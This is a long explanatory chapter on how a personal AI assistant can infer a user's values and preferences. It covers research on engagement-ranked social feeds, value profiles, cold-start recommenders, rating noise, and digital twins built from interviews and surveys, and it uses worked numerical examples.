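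Their example is a poker hand. Alice holds a full house, Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would help, but only if the observer assumes that she acts sensibly then.

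Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity doesn't help here, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. One is that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. Another is that the person always wants to do exactly what they are doing, and so never makes a mistake. Any sensible explanation also has an opposite that is about as simple, in which the person wants the reverse of everything and is systematically bad at getting it.

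They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation. That length depends on the programming language, but they argue the result holds for any reasonable one. They also argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones.

People can guess what others want, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what humans tend to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions, and a designer has to build some into any system that infers values.

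The most common assumption is that people usually pick the better option and err at random. In the standard version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. If Wendy picks the cheaper of two cartridges eight times out of ten, its estimated value exceeds the other's by ln(8/2), or about 1.4. The assumption works for random errors but fails for regular ones. If Wendy puts off dealing with the supplier ten times out of ten against her own wishes, each delay still raises the probability the system assigns to her wanting to delay.

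A designer can instead assume a particular bias, such as giving too much weight to the present, and have the system estimate its strength along with the person's preferences. This corrects only the biases that the designer thought of. The designer can also assume that what people say about a habit on reflection is better evidence of their values than the habit itself. The assistant would then treat Wendy's delays as mistakes because they annoy her. But it would have to ask her about them, and people's judgments of their own rationality can change with the wording of the question.

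### What people engage with and what they say they want

Researchers can measure how far people's behavior departs from what they say they want. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American users of Twitter, now X, in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each person, mostly by predicting what they would reply to, repost or linger on. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

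Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when an algorithm chose their tweets than when they saw the latest ones. But users rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than the tweets in the chronological list, and they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower. If time spent reflected what people wanted, they should have clearly preferred the algorithm's choices.

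These differences are small, but the algorithm changed the content of the feed more than the ratings suggest. The tweets it selected expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75. Because the comparison was with tweets from accounts people already followed, the extra anger didn't come simply from their choosing to follow angry accounts.

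Milli and colleagues then ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by what the person had said they wanted and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Asking people what they want can therefore make their feed more comfortable without making it fairer. When the researchers used hostility to break ties between tweets a person had rated equally, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side.

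The pool of tweets was tiny, and the algorithm had picked about half of it, so the results might differ on a platform with millions of tweets. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

Some types of behavior reflect users' stated values much better than others, according to Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They compared the values that 715 American users of X said they held, using Schwartz's list of 19, with the values a language model found in the posts in their feeds. Posts from accounts that users followed matched their stated values moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. For posts that the algorithm promoted, the correlation was −0.15.

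| Correlation with the person's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Posts the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |

People repost things they agree with, but they often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that arguing with a post leads the algorithm to show more posts like it, which leads to more arguing. They haven't tested that explanation experimentally, and their records of personal engagement cover just 961 actions by 149 people.

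An assistant that reads email could make the same mistake. Wendy might write four messages to her phone company about a wrong charge in a week when she writes one to her father. Counting messages would make the phone company look more important to her than her father. Safer evidence comes from things she does on purpose and would do again, such as saving an article or recommending a plumber to a friend.

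### Writing a profile from past ratings

Once a designer has chosen which behavior to use, the assistant needs a way to turn it into a profile. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) uses two language models to do this. The first reads some of a person's past ratings, such as which comments they found toxic, and writes a short description of the values that would explain those ratings. The second reads only this description and predicts how the person rated other items. The researchers trained the second model on some people and tested it on others.

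To compare different kinds of information about a person, they measured how much each kind improved the predictions. The model gives a probability to every possible answer, and its loss on an item is −log(the probability it gave to the person's actual answer). A confident correct prediction has a loss near zero, and a confident wrong one has a large loss. The usable information in a description is

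average loss without the description − average loss with it

where both averages come from ratings the model hasn't seen, and the researchers train a separate model for each condition.

Suppose the model gives Wendy's actual answers a probability of 0.50 with no information about her, 0.70 given her past ratings and 0.65 given a profile written from those ratings. The loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability, so the losses are 1.00, 0.51 and 0.62 bits. Her ratings therefore provide 0.49 bits of information per answer and the profile provides 0.38, so the profile keeps 78% of the information in her ratings.

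Sorensen and colleagues tested this on six datasets of ratings, covering political opinions in the US and the UK, hate speech, toxic chatbot replies, moral judgments and preferences between chatbot answers. Past ratings carried the most information, and on the four larger datasets the best profiles kept over 70% of it. Five datasets included demographic facts such as age and gender. Profiles predicted better than demographics on four of these, though two of the four were small and gave noisy results. The exception was a survey of American opinion in which party affiliation predicted a lot. Profiles and demographics together usually predicted better than either did alone.

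Losing up to 30% of the information may be worth it, because Wendy can read and correct a paragraph, which she can't do with 200 ratings. The researchers also tried giving each person whichever profile from a small shared set best fitted their ratings. For American opinions and toxic replies, eight shared profiles predicted about as well as individual ones, so an assistant could store less about each user. But shared profiles lost much more information on hate speech and moral judgments, where people's disagreements didn't fall into a few types.

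These ratings are also cleaner evidence than most behavior. Raters were asked to judge each item, so they probably paid attention, and the profile was tested on the same kind of items it was built from. A profile that predicts which comments Wendy finds toxic may not help with her shopping. A profile written from her clicks would also include whatever she clicked on impulsively.

### What a month of chat reveals

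Chat logs are less structured than ratings. In Yun and colleagues' study, 20 people texted a chatbot about anything they liked, sending an average of 159 messages each. A language model then used the logs to predict their answers to the 57-item questionnaire. It matched their exact answers 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. Across the 19 values, its scores had a rank correlation of about 0.58 with people's own.

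A model that guessed 5 every time on a six-point scale would be within one point whenever someone answered 4, 5 or 6. Yun and colleagues therefore also report weighted kappa, which penalizes large misses more than small ones. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Value | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Humility | 59% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 79% | 0.41 |
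| Personal safety | 59% | 0.31 |
| Tradition | 54% | 0.15 |
| Wealth | 49% | 0.11 |
| Saving face | 51% | 0.07 |
| Thinking for yourself | 75% | 0.01 |

The last row shows why closeness can mislead. The model's predictions for thinking for yourself were usually within a point, but they didn't distinguish people who cared about it more from those who cared less. People's answers to the three items on this value were barely consistent with each other (alpha 0.18), so there may have been little to predict.

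Besides overestimating self-direction and underestimating tradition, the model made several kinds of mistakes that a designer could watch for:

- It treated silence as indifference. One man never mentioned national security, so the model gave it 2 out of 6, while he had answered 5.
- It read too much into details. It partly based a low score for wealth on a participant's cheap kebab.
- It confused feelings with values. A woman who wrote that she was "embarrassed to exist" got 6 for avoiding public shame. She had given herself a 3, because she didn't much care what others thought of her.
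- It exaggerated. A man who enjoyed provoking the chatbot got 5 out of 6 for wanting power over people. He had answered 2 and said he was only curious.

The questionnaire wasn't always right either. One participant realized she had misread some items, and another said she tended to pick answers in the middle. When participants compared unlabeled charts of the two sets of scores, 15 of the 20 preferred the chart from their own answers and five preferred the model's. The man who hadn't mentioned national security started to agree with the model after reading its explanation, so a user may accept an inference only because the explanation is well written.

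Yun and colleagues also had a model answer five questions as each participant would. Two were about wealth and community, and participants wrote the other three, such as "What does love mean to you?" Participants then rated how much each answer sounded like them, from 0% to 100%, without knowing what each answer was based on. The average rating was 77% for answers based on their chats, 73% for answers based on their questionnaire scores, 51% for answers based on random values, and 35% for answers from a deliberately opposite character.

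The gap between chats and questionnaires is only 0.2 points on the original six-point scale, which could easily be chance with 20 people. It may also reflect writing style more than values, because the chat version's data included examples of how people write, and the rating combined an answer's content with its style. The questionnaire version had only 19 numbers and did nearly as well. The participants were 23 on average and came from the researchers' own networks, so results might differ for an older user like Wendy.

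### Which inferences users accept

An accurate inference can still be unwelcome. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model could infer about them from their chats. The users rated 215 inferences in total. Nearly all of them rated 12 each, six they found striking and six the tool had scored as especially sensitive.

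The 18 participants' average comfort with the inferences was about 4 out of 5, and they were more often curious than upset. But 14 of them were uncomfortable with at least one inference. They were least comfortable with inferences that were both intrusive and surprising, which averaged 1.7. Intrusive inferences that they had expected averaged 3.2. This suggests that an assistant could avoid some of the discomfort by telling users early what kinds of things it infers about them.

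Some inferences were wrong. The tool treated a detail from a job advertisement that one person had pasted in as a fact about that person, and it treated another person's single request as a habit. People rated 166 inferences as accurate but thought the system didn't need to know 23 of them. One participant used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no reason for it to remember anything about family.

Comfort also depended on who would use the inference:

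| Who uses the inference, and for what | Average comfort (1–5) |
|---|---|
| The AI company, to improve conversations | 3.75 |
| Advertisers, to choose ads | 2.58 |
| Other companies' tools, to act for the user | 2.34 |

Monteiro and colleagues paired each recipient with one use, so it isn't clear whether people objected to the recipient or the use. Some participants also didn't understand the idea of a tool that acts for them. The sample was small and knew AI well, and the general public may be warier. Still, 17 of the 20 participants in Yun and colleagues' study also worried about companies building value profiles, even though most said they weren't uneasy about AI analyzing their chats.

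The lowest number in the table matters most for Wendy's assistant, because buying things means dealing with other companies. The assistant can use her fear of debt to choose a payment plan without telling the shop about it. Participants wanted to correct wrong inferences, keep some accurate ones private and let others expire once a task was over. To do that, Wendy would need to see each inference next to the messages it came from. Even then, she could speak only for herself, and her email also mentions her brother's hospital stay and her father's health. Neither of them agreed to let an assistant draw conclusions about them.

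## Starting with a user on whom there is no data

On Wendy's first evening with the assistant, it has none of her orders, chats or ratings to learn from. Designers of recommender systems, the software that suggests movies, songs or products, call this the cold-start problem. Many of these systems use collaborative filtering, which finds people whose ratings resemble the user's and recommends what those people liked. Until Wendy has rated something, the system can't match her with similar users.

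Designers usually begin in one of four ways:

- Show everybody the same popular items.
- Ask the user to rate a few items.
- Ask a few fixed questions and assign the user to a ready-made type, such as "cautious shopper".
- Ask for a sentence or two in the user's own words.

Recommending popular items takes no effort from the user, so it suits a shop that has to recommend something before a visitor has done anything. Ready-made user types work only if the designer has found the right ones, and types that fit shoppers won't fit moviegoers. Ratings and written descriptions reveal more about the individual, but the usefulness of ratings depends heavily on which items the designer picks for users to rate.

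### Choosing what to ask about

*Getting to Know You* (Rashid, Albert and colleagues, 2002) explains the difficulty with two examples. A food site learns little when a new user says she likes vanilla ice cream, because most people do. A travel site that asks her whether she liked Burkina Faso will probably learn only that she hasn't been there, because few people have.

A good item is one that the user probably knows and that people disagree about. The usual measure of disagreement is entropy, which gives the average information in an answer, in bits. If a share *p* of viewers like a movie and the rest don't, the entropy is

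−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when opinion splits evenly and close to 0 when nearly everyone agrees. Multiplying it by the chance that the user has seen the movie gives the information a designer can expect from asking about it. Three invented movies show the trade-off:

| Movie | Chance she has seen it | Viewers who like it | Bits per rating | Expected bits per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
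| Popular | 60% | 90% | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Divisive but obscure | 5% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Fairly well known, mixed opinions | 40% | 70% | 0.88 | 0.35 |

Rashid and colleagues tested several ways of choosing which movies to ask a new user to rate on MovieLens, a movie site run by their research group at the University of Minnesota. They began with a simulation using 7,335 people who had each rated at least 200 movies. They hid each person's ratings, simulated showing them 30 to 90 movies, revealed the ratings for any of those movies the person had rated, and used these to predict the rest.

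Choosing movies by popularity times entropy gave the most accurate predictions, with popularity alone close behind. Entropy alone did worst because it picked movies that hardly anyone had seen. In a pilot with real users, two people each had to look through several hundred titles to find ten they could rate.

The researchers also tried a personalized method, which used the movies a user had already rated to pick others that the same audience tended to have seen. It found by far the most movies that people could rate, but predictions from 57 of these ratings per person were only about as accurate as predictions from eight ratings of randomly chosen movies. Rashid and colleagues suspect that the method kept showing the same kind of movie. Once someone has rated a Star Trek movie, the system shows them all the others, and a fan's seventh Star Trek rating adds almost no information to the first.

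They then tried the more promising methods on 351 people signing up for the site. New users saw pages of ten movies until they had rated at least ten.

| How the site chose movies | Average pages needed | Gave up before finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular first | 1.9 | 11% |
| Personalized | 2.3 | 11% |
| Popularity and entropy combined | 4.0 | 14% |
| Old method, mostly random | 7.0 | 21% |

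People who declined to take part in the experiment got the old method, so that group may have been less patient to begin with. The live test also measured only effort, so the evidence on accuracy comes from the simulation, which used data from people keen enough to rate 200 movies.

Popular items look like the best compromise for a sign-up form, but they have a long-term drawback. Popular movies collect more ratings, which makes them easier to recommend and so brings them still more ratings. Rashid and colleagues suggest mixing in a few random items to counter this.

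The same reasoning applies to an assistant's first questions. Asking Wendy whether she likes to save money would reveal little, because almost everyone does. Asking which airline lounge she prefers wouldn't help much either, since she rarely flies and probably has no preference. "Would you pay more to buy from a local shop?" is better, because most people face that choice and they disagree about it.

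### A few sentences instead of ratings

Older recommender systems needed ratings to compare people and could make little use of written descriptions, but language models can use both. Sanner, Balog and colleagues (2023) ran the first careful comparison of descriptions and ratings, with 153 paid participants, in *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders*.

Each participant wrote a short paragraph about the movies they liked and another about those they disliked, then named five movies they liked and five they disliked. Participants took a median of 67 seconds to describe what they liked and 174 seconds to name five movies they liked. The descriptions were simple; one person wrote that comedies are fun to watch with friends.

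Participants then rated 40 movies from 1 to 5, including ones they hadn't seen, which they judged from a picture and a short synopsis. Twenty were random picks, ten of them from the 1,000 most popular movies. Another ten came from a standard recommender that used the movies the participant had named, and the last ten came from a search that matched the participant's description to movie reviews.

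Sanner and colleagues gave a person's description to a version of Google's PaLM language model, calculated how likely each of the 40 movie titles was to come next in the text, and ranked the movies by that probability. The prompt that generally worked best also included three other people's descriptions and favorite movies as examples.

The researchers scored each ranking on its top ten movies. A movie the person had rated 5 was worth four points, a 4 two points, a 3 one point, and anything lower zero. Points counted for less further down the ranking. They then divided the total by the total for a perfect ranking, so the best possible score is 1.

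| Method | Movies the person hadn't seen | Randomly picked movies |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.511 | 0.532 |
| Most popular first | 0.534 | 0.624 |
| Four standard recommenders, from liked movies | 0.559–0.577 | 0.592–0.644 |
| Language model, from liked movies | 0.572 | 0.636 |
| Language model, from the description | 0.571 | 0.650 |
| Language model, from both | 0.570 | 0.640 |

The description did about as well as the list of movies and took less than half the time to produce. The margins of error are around 0.03 or 0.04, so the differences among the last four rows mean little. The language model's competitive results were surprising in 2023 because PaLM had no training for the task, while the standard recommenders had learned from huge collections of ratings.

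However, none of the methods did much better than listing the most popular movies first, which partly explains why a minute of writing and three minutes of picking movies were about equally useful. On unseen movies, the description raised the score from 0.534 to 0.571.

Participants also rewrote their descriptions while looking at their five favorite movies. This took more than twice as long, but the new versions predicted no better. Adding what people disliked made no meaningful difference. On the full set of 40 movies, the best standard recommenders scored 0.67 and the description scored 0.64, but that set included ten movies that one of those recommenders had picked.

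The study covered only movies and descriptions in English. It measured which unseen movies people thought they would like, not which ones they enjoyed after watching.

### Learning from the first choices

PaLM is now long out of date, and researchers have moved beyond single descriptions. Li and colleagues had a model ask users questions, and Sorensen and colleagues used profiles written from past ratings. But a new user has no past ratings, so the system has to start with guesses and update them as the user makes choices.

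Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *HyperTrace*, describe a system that does this. GPT-5 reads the user's first message and writes five guesses about what the user wants, such as "prefers short, practical answers". Each time the user picks one response over others, the system updates the weight of each guess:

new weight ∝ old weight × probability the guess gave to the user's choice

Suppose the assistant has two equally weighted guesses about Wendy, that she wants the cheapest option and that she wants a local one. She then buys toner online. The assistant had put the probability of that choice at 0.8 if the first guess was right and 0.3 if the second was. Multiplying each probability by the starting weight of 0.5 gives 0.40 and 0.15, which become 0.73 and 0.27 when rescaled to add up to 1. The assistant now leans toward "cheapest" but hasn't ruled out "local".

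HyperTrace skips greetings and typos, which aren't evidence of preferences. It also stores long-term preferences separately from what the user wants in the current conversation, so one request for a detailed answer doesn't have to change the whole profile.

Shen and colleagues tested the system on records of 50 real people choosing between chatbot responses. After 20 turns, it predicted 61% of their choices, 22 percentage points more than on the first turn. A simpler method, in which GPT-5 kept a running summary of the user's preferences, reached 54%. With 50 simulated users, the figures were 38% for the system and 30% for the running summary. The early and late turns involved different choices, so some of the improvement over time may have come from the later choices being easier. The lead over the running summary is better evidence because both methods were tested on the same choices, though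 20 choices is a long time for a new user to wait.

Wendy could avoid the wait if she brought a profile with her. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization*, propose profiles that users own and can let a new service read. They add that users would need to be able to share only part of a profile, limit what a company does with it, and withdraw it later. They don't test how well a profile from one service works in another.

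### How noisy ratings are

Whatever a new user answers first, she might answer differently next time. In 2009 the researcher Xavier Amatriain and his colleagues had people rate the same movies three times, a design that Sguerra, Hennequin and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability*, describe as a common way to measure this inconsistency. On a five-star scale, the typical gap between two rounds of ratings was between 0.56 and 0.82 stars. (This is the root-mean-square difference, which gives extra weight to large gaps.)

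Jasberg and Sizov (2017), in *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, found something similar with trailers for movies and TV shows. They had 67 people rate the same five trailers five times each, with other trailers mixed in to make earlier ratings harder to remember. In 213 of the 335 combinations of person and trailer (64%), the person changed the rating at least once.

These inconsistencies limit how accurate any recommender can be. Even a system that knew a person's average rating for every movie would miss the random part of each new rating. Its typical error would be

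√(average variance of a person's repeated ratings of the same item)

Researchers call this limit the magic barrier. Jasberg and Sizov put it at 0.73 stars in their experiment, but they counted only the 213 combinations in which the rating changed. Including the 122 in which it didn't lowers the estimate to about 0.58.

The gap between a person's two ratings of the same item is larger than this limit because both ratings contain noise. If the errors are independent, the gap is √2 times the limit, so Amatriain's gaps of 0.56 to 0.82 stars imply a limit of about 0.39 to 0.58 stars. As with Wendy's either-or questions, a very good predictor could predict a person's later ratings more accurately than their own earlier ratings do.

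Asking again is one way to reduce the noise. According to an abstract by Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues in ACM RecSys' *Session*, a second rating of an old item can sometimes help more than a first rating of a new one. Their 2011 patent application, *Denoising explicit feedback for recommender systems*, proposes keeping whichever of the two ratings is closer to the middle of the scale, and dropping the item if they are far apart. Rechecking very high and very low ratings improved predictions more than rechecking those near the middle, even though people are less consistent about movies they rate near the middle. This is probably because very high and very low ratings have more influence on what the system recommends. An assistant that will act on Wendy's strongest statements should therefore check those first.

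Some people also rate more consistently than others. Said and Bellogín (2018), in *Coherence and Inconsistencies in Rating Behavior*, had 306 users of a movie site rate movies a second time. They also developed a way to spot inconsistent users without asking twice, by measuring how much a person's ratings vary among movies that share a feature, such as genre. Recommendations were more accurate for the consistent users.

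Behavior is noisy too, and repeated behavior doesn't always show more clearly what someone likes. Many systems assume that the more often someone plays a song, the more they like it. Sguerra and colleagues, who work at the music service Deezer, point out that interest in a new song tends to rise over the first few plays and then fall as people tire of it. A low play count can therefore mean that the listener dislikes the song or isn't used to it yet, and a listener who has played a song many times may be tired of it. In their tests, recommendations improved when the system took into account how consistently people listened or skipped.

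### When choices should outweigh the description

Wendy wrote that she likes to buy from local shops, and then she starts buying. How quickly should the assistant shift from relying on her description to relying on her purchases?

Suppose it estimates how much she cares about local shops on a scale from 0 to 10. Her description suggests 8, and this estimate has a variance of 0.5, so it is typically off by about 0.7 points (√0.5). One purchase is a much rougher guide, with a variance of 4 and a typical error of 2 points. The standard way to combine independent estimates is to weight each by 1 divided by its variance. The description gets a weight of 1/0.5 = 2 and each purchase gets 1/4 = 0.25, so eight purchases carry as much weight as the description. After *n* purchases,

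combined estimate = (2 × description + 0.25n × average of purchases) / (2 + 0.25n)

If her purchases average 3, the estimate is 7.0 after two purchases, 5.5 after eight and 4.25 after 24.

A vaguer description should take fewer purchases to outweigh. If Wendy had written "I like local shops when it makes sense", the variance might be 2 instead of 0.5. The description's weight would then be 0.5, and two purchases together would have the same weight.

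Her purchases may also share an error, such as one caused by her habit of using the retailer that has her card details. Suppose the shared error has a variance of 1, on top of the separate error in each purchase. Averaging reduces the separate errors but not the shared one, so the average of *n* purchases has a variance of 1 + 4/n. This variance never falls below 1, however many purchases she makes, so the purchases together can never have more than half the weight of the original description.

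| Number of purchases | Clear description | Vague description | Clear description, purchases share an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 7.3 |
| 8 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 6.8 |
| 24 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 6.5 |

A designer who overlooks the shared error will get an estimate of 4.25 after 24 purchases, with a standard error of only 0.35. More purchases make the assistant more confident without correcting the error. If the designer knows the size of the bias, the assistant can adjust for it before combining the purchases with the description. For example, if saved card details make purchases look two points less local than people's preferences, the assistant should raise the average from 3 to 5.

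The assistant can also use the formula to tell when not to average. After eight purchases with no shared error, the description and the purchases each have a variance of 0.5, so the difference between them has a standard error of 1. Wendy's differ by 5 points, which would almost never happen by chance. Either she meant something else by "local", or something other than her preferences is driving her purchases. An estimate of 5.5 would fit neither explanation, so the assistant should ask her.

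For yes-or-no choices, the designer can treat the description as a number of imaginary past choices and add the real ones to the count. Sguerra and colleagues use this method for listens and skips. If Wendy's description counts as six local purchases and two online ones, the assistant's first estimate is that she will buy locally 75% of the time. If she then makes only two of her next eight purchases locally, the estimate falls to (6 + 2)/(8 + 8), or 50%.

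A designer can find the variances by comparing descriptions with a fuller measure for a sample of users, and by looking at how much each person's purchases vary. But variation between purchases doesn't show an error they all share, so the designer also needs a different kind of evidence, such as what people buy when the local shop also has their card details.

### Steering a feed in plain language

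Social media companies have plenty of behavior to learn from, but they have also begun to ask users to describe their interests. In December 2025, Instagram introduced "Your Algorithm" for Reels, its feed of short videos. The feature shows users a summary of their top interests and lets them type in topics (Arab News, *Instagram users given new algorithm controls*, 2025). Users can remove an interest or tap on it to see the kinds of videos it covers, which helps when a label like "fitness" is ambiguous. The feature started in the US, and Social Media Today reported in 2026 that Instagram had extended it to all English-speaking users.

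Threads, also owned by Meta, followed with "Dear Algo" on 11 February 2026. *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (Meta, 2026) gives the examples of asking for more posts during a live basketball game and fewer about a TV show the user hasn't caught up on. A request changes the feed for three days, and users can repost somebody else's request to apply it to their own feed. Meta launched the feature in the US, the UK, Australia and New Zealand. Meta's general guide to its controls, *User Control*, lists the two features together as ways to enter topics directly.

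The three-day limit suits requests that express temporary preferences rather than values, such as Liu and colleagues' example of someone who wants no emotionally intense content this week. An assistant needs both kinds of instruction and should store an end date with the temporary ones. For example, Wendy may want no sad news while her father is ill, but her dislike of debt shouldn't expire after three days.

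Little public evidence shows how many people use these controls or whether they prefer the feeds they get. Social Media Today was skeptical, writing that "Your Algorithm" could give people "at least the illusion" of influence. A company could find out by offering the control to a random half of its users and asking both halves to rate the posts they see.

The effect of a request also depends on how heavily the system weighs it against clicks and replies. If the system counts every angry reply to a political post as independent evidence of interest, a few days of arguing will outweigh a request for less politics, just as 24 purchases outweighed Wendy's description.

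## Evidence from digital twins on which input predicts a person best

Wendy's description and questionnaire should each carry weight according to how well they predict what she will say and do later. The best evidence on this comes from digital twins like the ones Deng and colleagues built from their interviews, because researchers can compare the inputs directly by giving the same model different data about the same people.

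### Building and scoring a twin

Most twins need no training, only a prompt. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Collect data on a person, such as an interview transcript, along with their answers to some separate test questions.
2. Put the data in a prompt and tell the model to answer exactly as this person would.
3. Add a few test questions with their answer options, and let the model choose.
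4. Compare its choices with the person's own answers.
5. Ask the person the same test questions again a few weeks later, to measure retest agreement.

The simplest score is exact agreement, the share of questions on which the twin picks the same option as the person. For rating scales, researchers often use closeness instead:

closeness = 1 − (average distance between the two answers ÷ length of the scale)

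On a scale from 1 to 7, a miss of one step costs a sixth.

As with the predictions from chat logs, both scores can be high even if the model has no information about the person. Researchers therefore compare the twins' scores with the scores from guessing the most common answer to each question, or the average answer on a rating scale.

Correlation across people shows whether the twins tell people apart. Suppose five users answer 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4 on a seven-point scale. A program that predicts 3 for everyone has a closeness of 93%, but it can't distinguish between the users. Twins that predict 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5 have a closeness of 83%, but they rank the users correctly and have a perfect correlation of 1.

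*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared twins built from demographic facts with twins built from hundreds of the person's answers. For one outcome, a rating of lack of control, the extra data raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but closeness only from 0.892 to 0.907. Judged by closeness alone, the extra data would seem nearly worthless. But if the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, the demographic twins would correctly identify which of two random people gave the higher rating 53% of the time, and the richer twins 69% of the time.

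### Five inputs for the same 1,052 people

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough comparison of inputs, and in November 2026 the team updated it with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. In the study, 1,052 US adults each spent about two hours talking to an AI voice interviewer. Its script covered their life story, family, work, health, money and politics, and ended with "What do you value the most in your life?" The AI added an average of 82 follow-up questions, and participants spoke about 6,500 words each.

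Participants then answered a personality questionnaire and the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances. They also played five games for real money and took part in five short experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

The main test used 150 questions from the General Social Survey. The researchers had removed 27 others that nearly duplicated interview questions.

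| What the model received | Exact agreement | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (most common answer) | 59.3% | 0% |
| A paragraph the person wrote | 59.7% | 2% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 5% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Survey answers and interview | 72.8% | 67% |
| Retest agreement | 79.5% | 100% |

The gap is the difference between the agreement from always guessing the most common answer (59.3) and retest agreement (79.5), so the share closed is (agreement − 59.3) ÷ (79.5 − 59.3). Interviews and surveys each closed half of the gap, the two together closed two thirds, and the paragraph closed almost none.

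The interview and the surveys were good at different things:

| Type of question | Demographics | Paragraph | Surveys | Interview | Both | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political attitudes and voting | 62% | 59% | 69% | 67% | 71% | 78% |
| Social and moral attitudes | 61% | 59% | 68% | 65% | 69% | 79% |
| Self-descriptions, such as health and happiness | 45% | 48% | 62% | 66% | 68% | 76% |
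| Facts and behavior | 65% | 68% | 76% | 80% | 81% | 85% |

The interview predicted people's circumstances better than surveys did, partly because people had often mentioned the answers while being interviewed. A language model read 200 of the transcripts and judged that interviewees had stated or implied the answers to 70% of the questions about facts and behavior, but only 24% of the questions about social and moral attitudes. Values are closer to attitudes than to circumstances, so surveys have a slight advantage for Wendy's assistant.

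Training a model on other people's answers also helped, but only if the model had detailed data on the person it was predicting. Park and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers to the same questions. It reached 75.2% when given a person's interview and survey answers, but only 62.2% when given just their demographics.

A conventional statistical model reached 72.6% from survey answers and demographics when trained on about 840 people's answers to each question. With 200 people's answers, it reached 69.8%, about the same as the interview twins. A company that has asked many users a question may therefore not need a language model to predict how the next user will answer it. A twin is more useful for questions that nobody has answered yet.

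The 2024 version of the study became known for a different figure, that twins built from interviews reached 85% of retest agreement. This is less impressive than it sounds, because on the current set of questions, giving everyone the most common answer would reach 75% of retest agreement (59.3 ÷ 79.5).

### Personality and choices about money

The researchers also predicted participants' openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, the Big Five traits that psychologists most often use to describe personality. To keep the test fair, they removed all the questions about a trait from the survey data before predicting it.

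The games measured behavior. In one, participants divided $5 between themselves and a stranger. In another, they decided how much of $4 to put into a pool that the researchers doubled and split among four players.

| What the model received | Big Five: correlation within a person | Big Five: average error (1–5 scale) | Games: average error (0–1 scale) | Games: correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
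| Demographics | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Paragraph | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Survey answers | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Interview | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Both | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Retest | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.44 |

Richer data clearly helped with personality. The correlations look high because they compare the five traits within one person, such as whether the model ranks Wendy's conscientiousness above her extraversion. Most people rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, so a model can score fairly well on this measure with little information about anyone. Telling people apart is harder. Across people, the interview twins' trait scores correlated with participants' own at 0.56 on average, compared with 0.86 for the retest.

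In the games, richer data didn't reduce the error. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, about the same as every kind of twin. Interviews and surveys helped slightly in telling generous players from selfish ones, but the correlation was 0.11, which is too weak to be of much use. The interviews contained little information useful for predicting choices, and the model that read the transcripts found a basis for a prediction in only 5.5% of cases.

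The games were the only test in which participants' choices affected how much money they earned, so the result matters for an assistant that will spend Wendy's money. But five one-off decisions involving strangers are very different from a year of household shopping, and participants' own choices were not very consistent between rounds.

### Was it a fair comparison?

The paragraph's poor result is weak evidence about how well a good self-description would do. Participants wrote it at the end of a long session, after the interview and all the surveys. The instructions told them to describe themselves as they might to a stranger, including their background, personality and demographics, and did not mention values. One example is 87 words long and covers the writer's family, friends, love of nature and taste for new restaurants. It gives a model almost no basis for predicting the writer's answer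 to a question about the death penalty.

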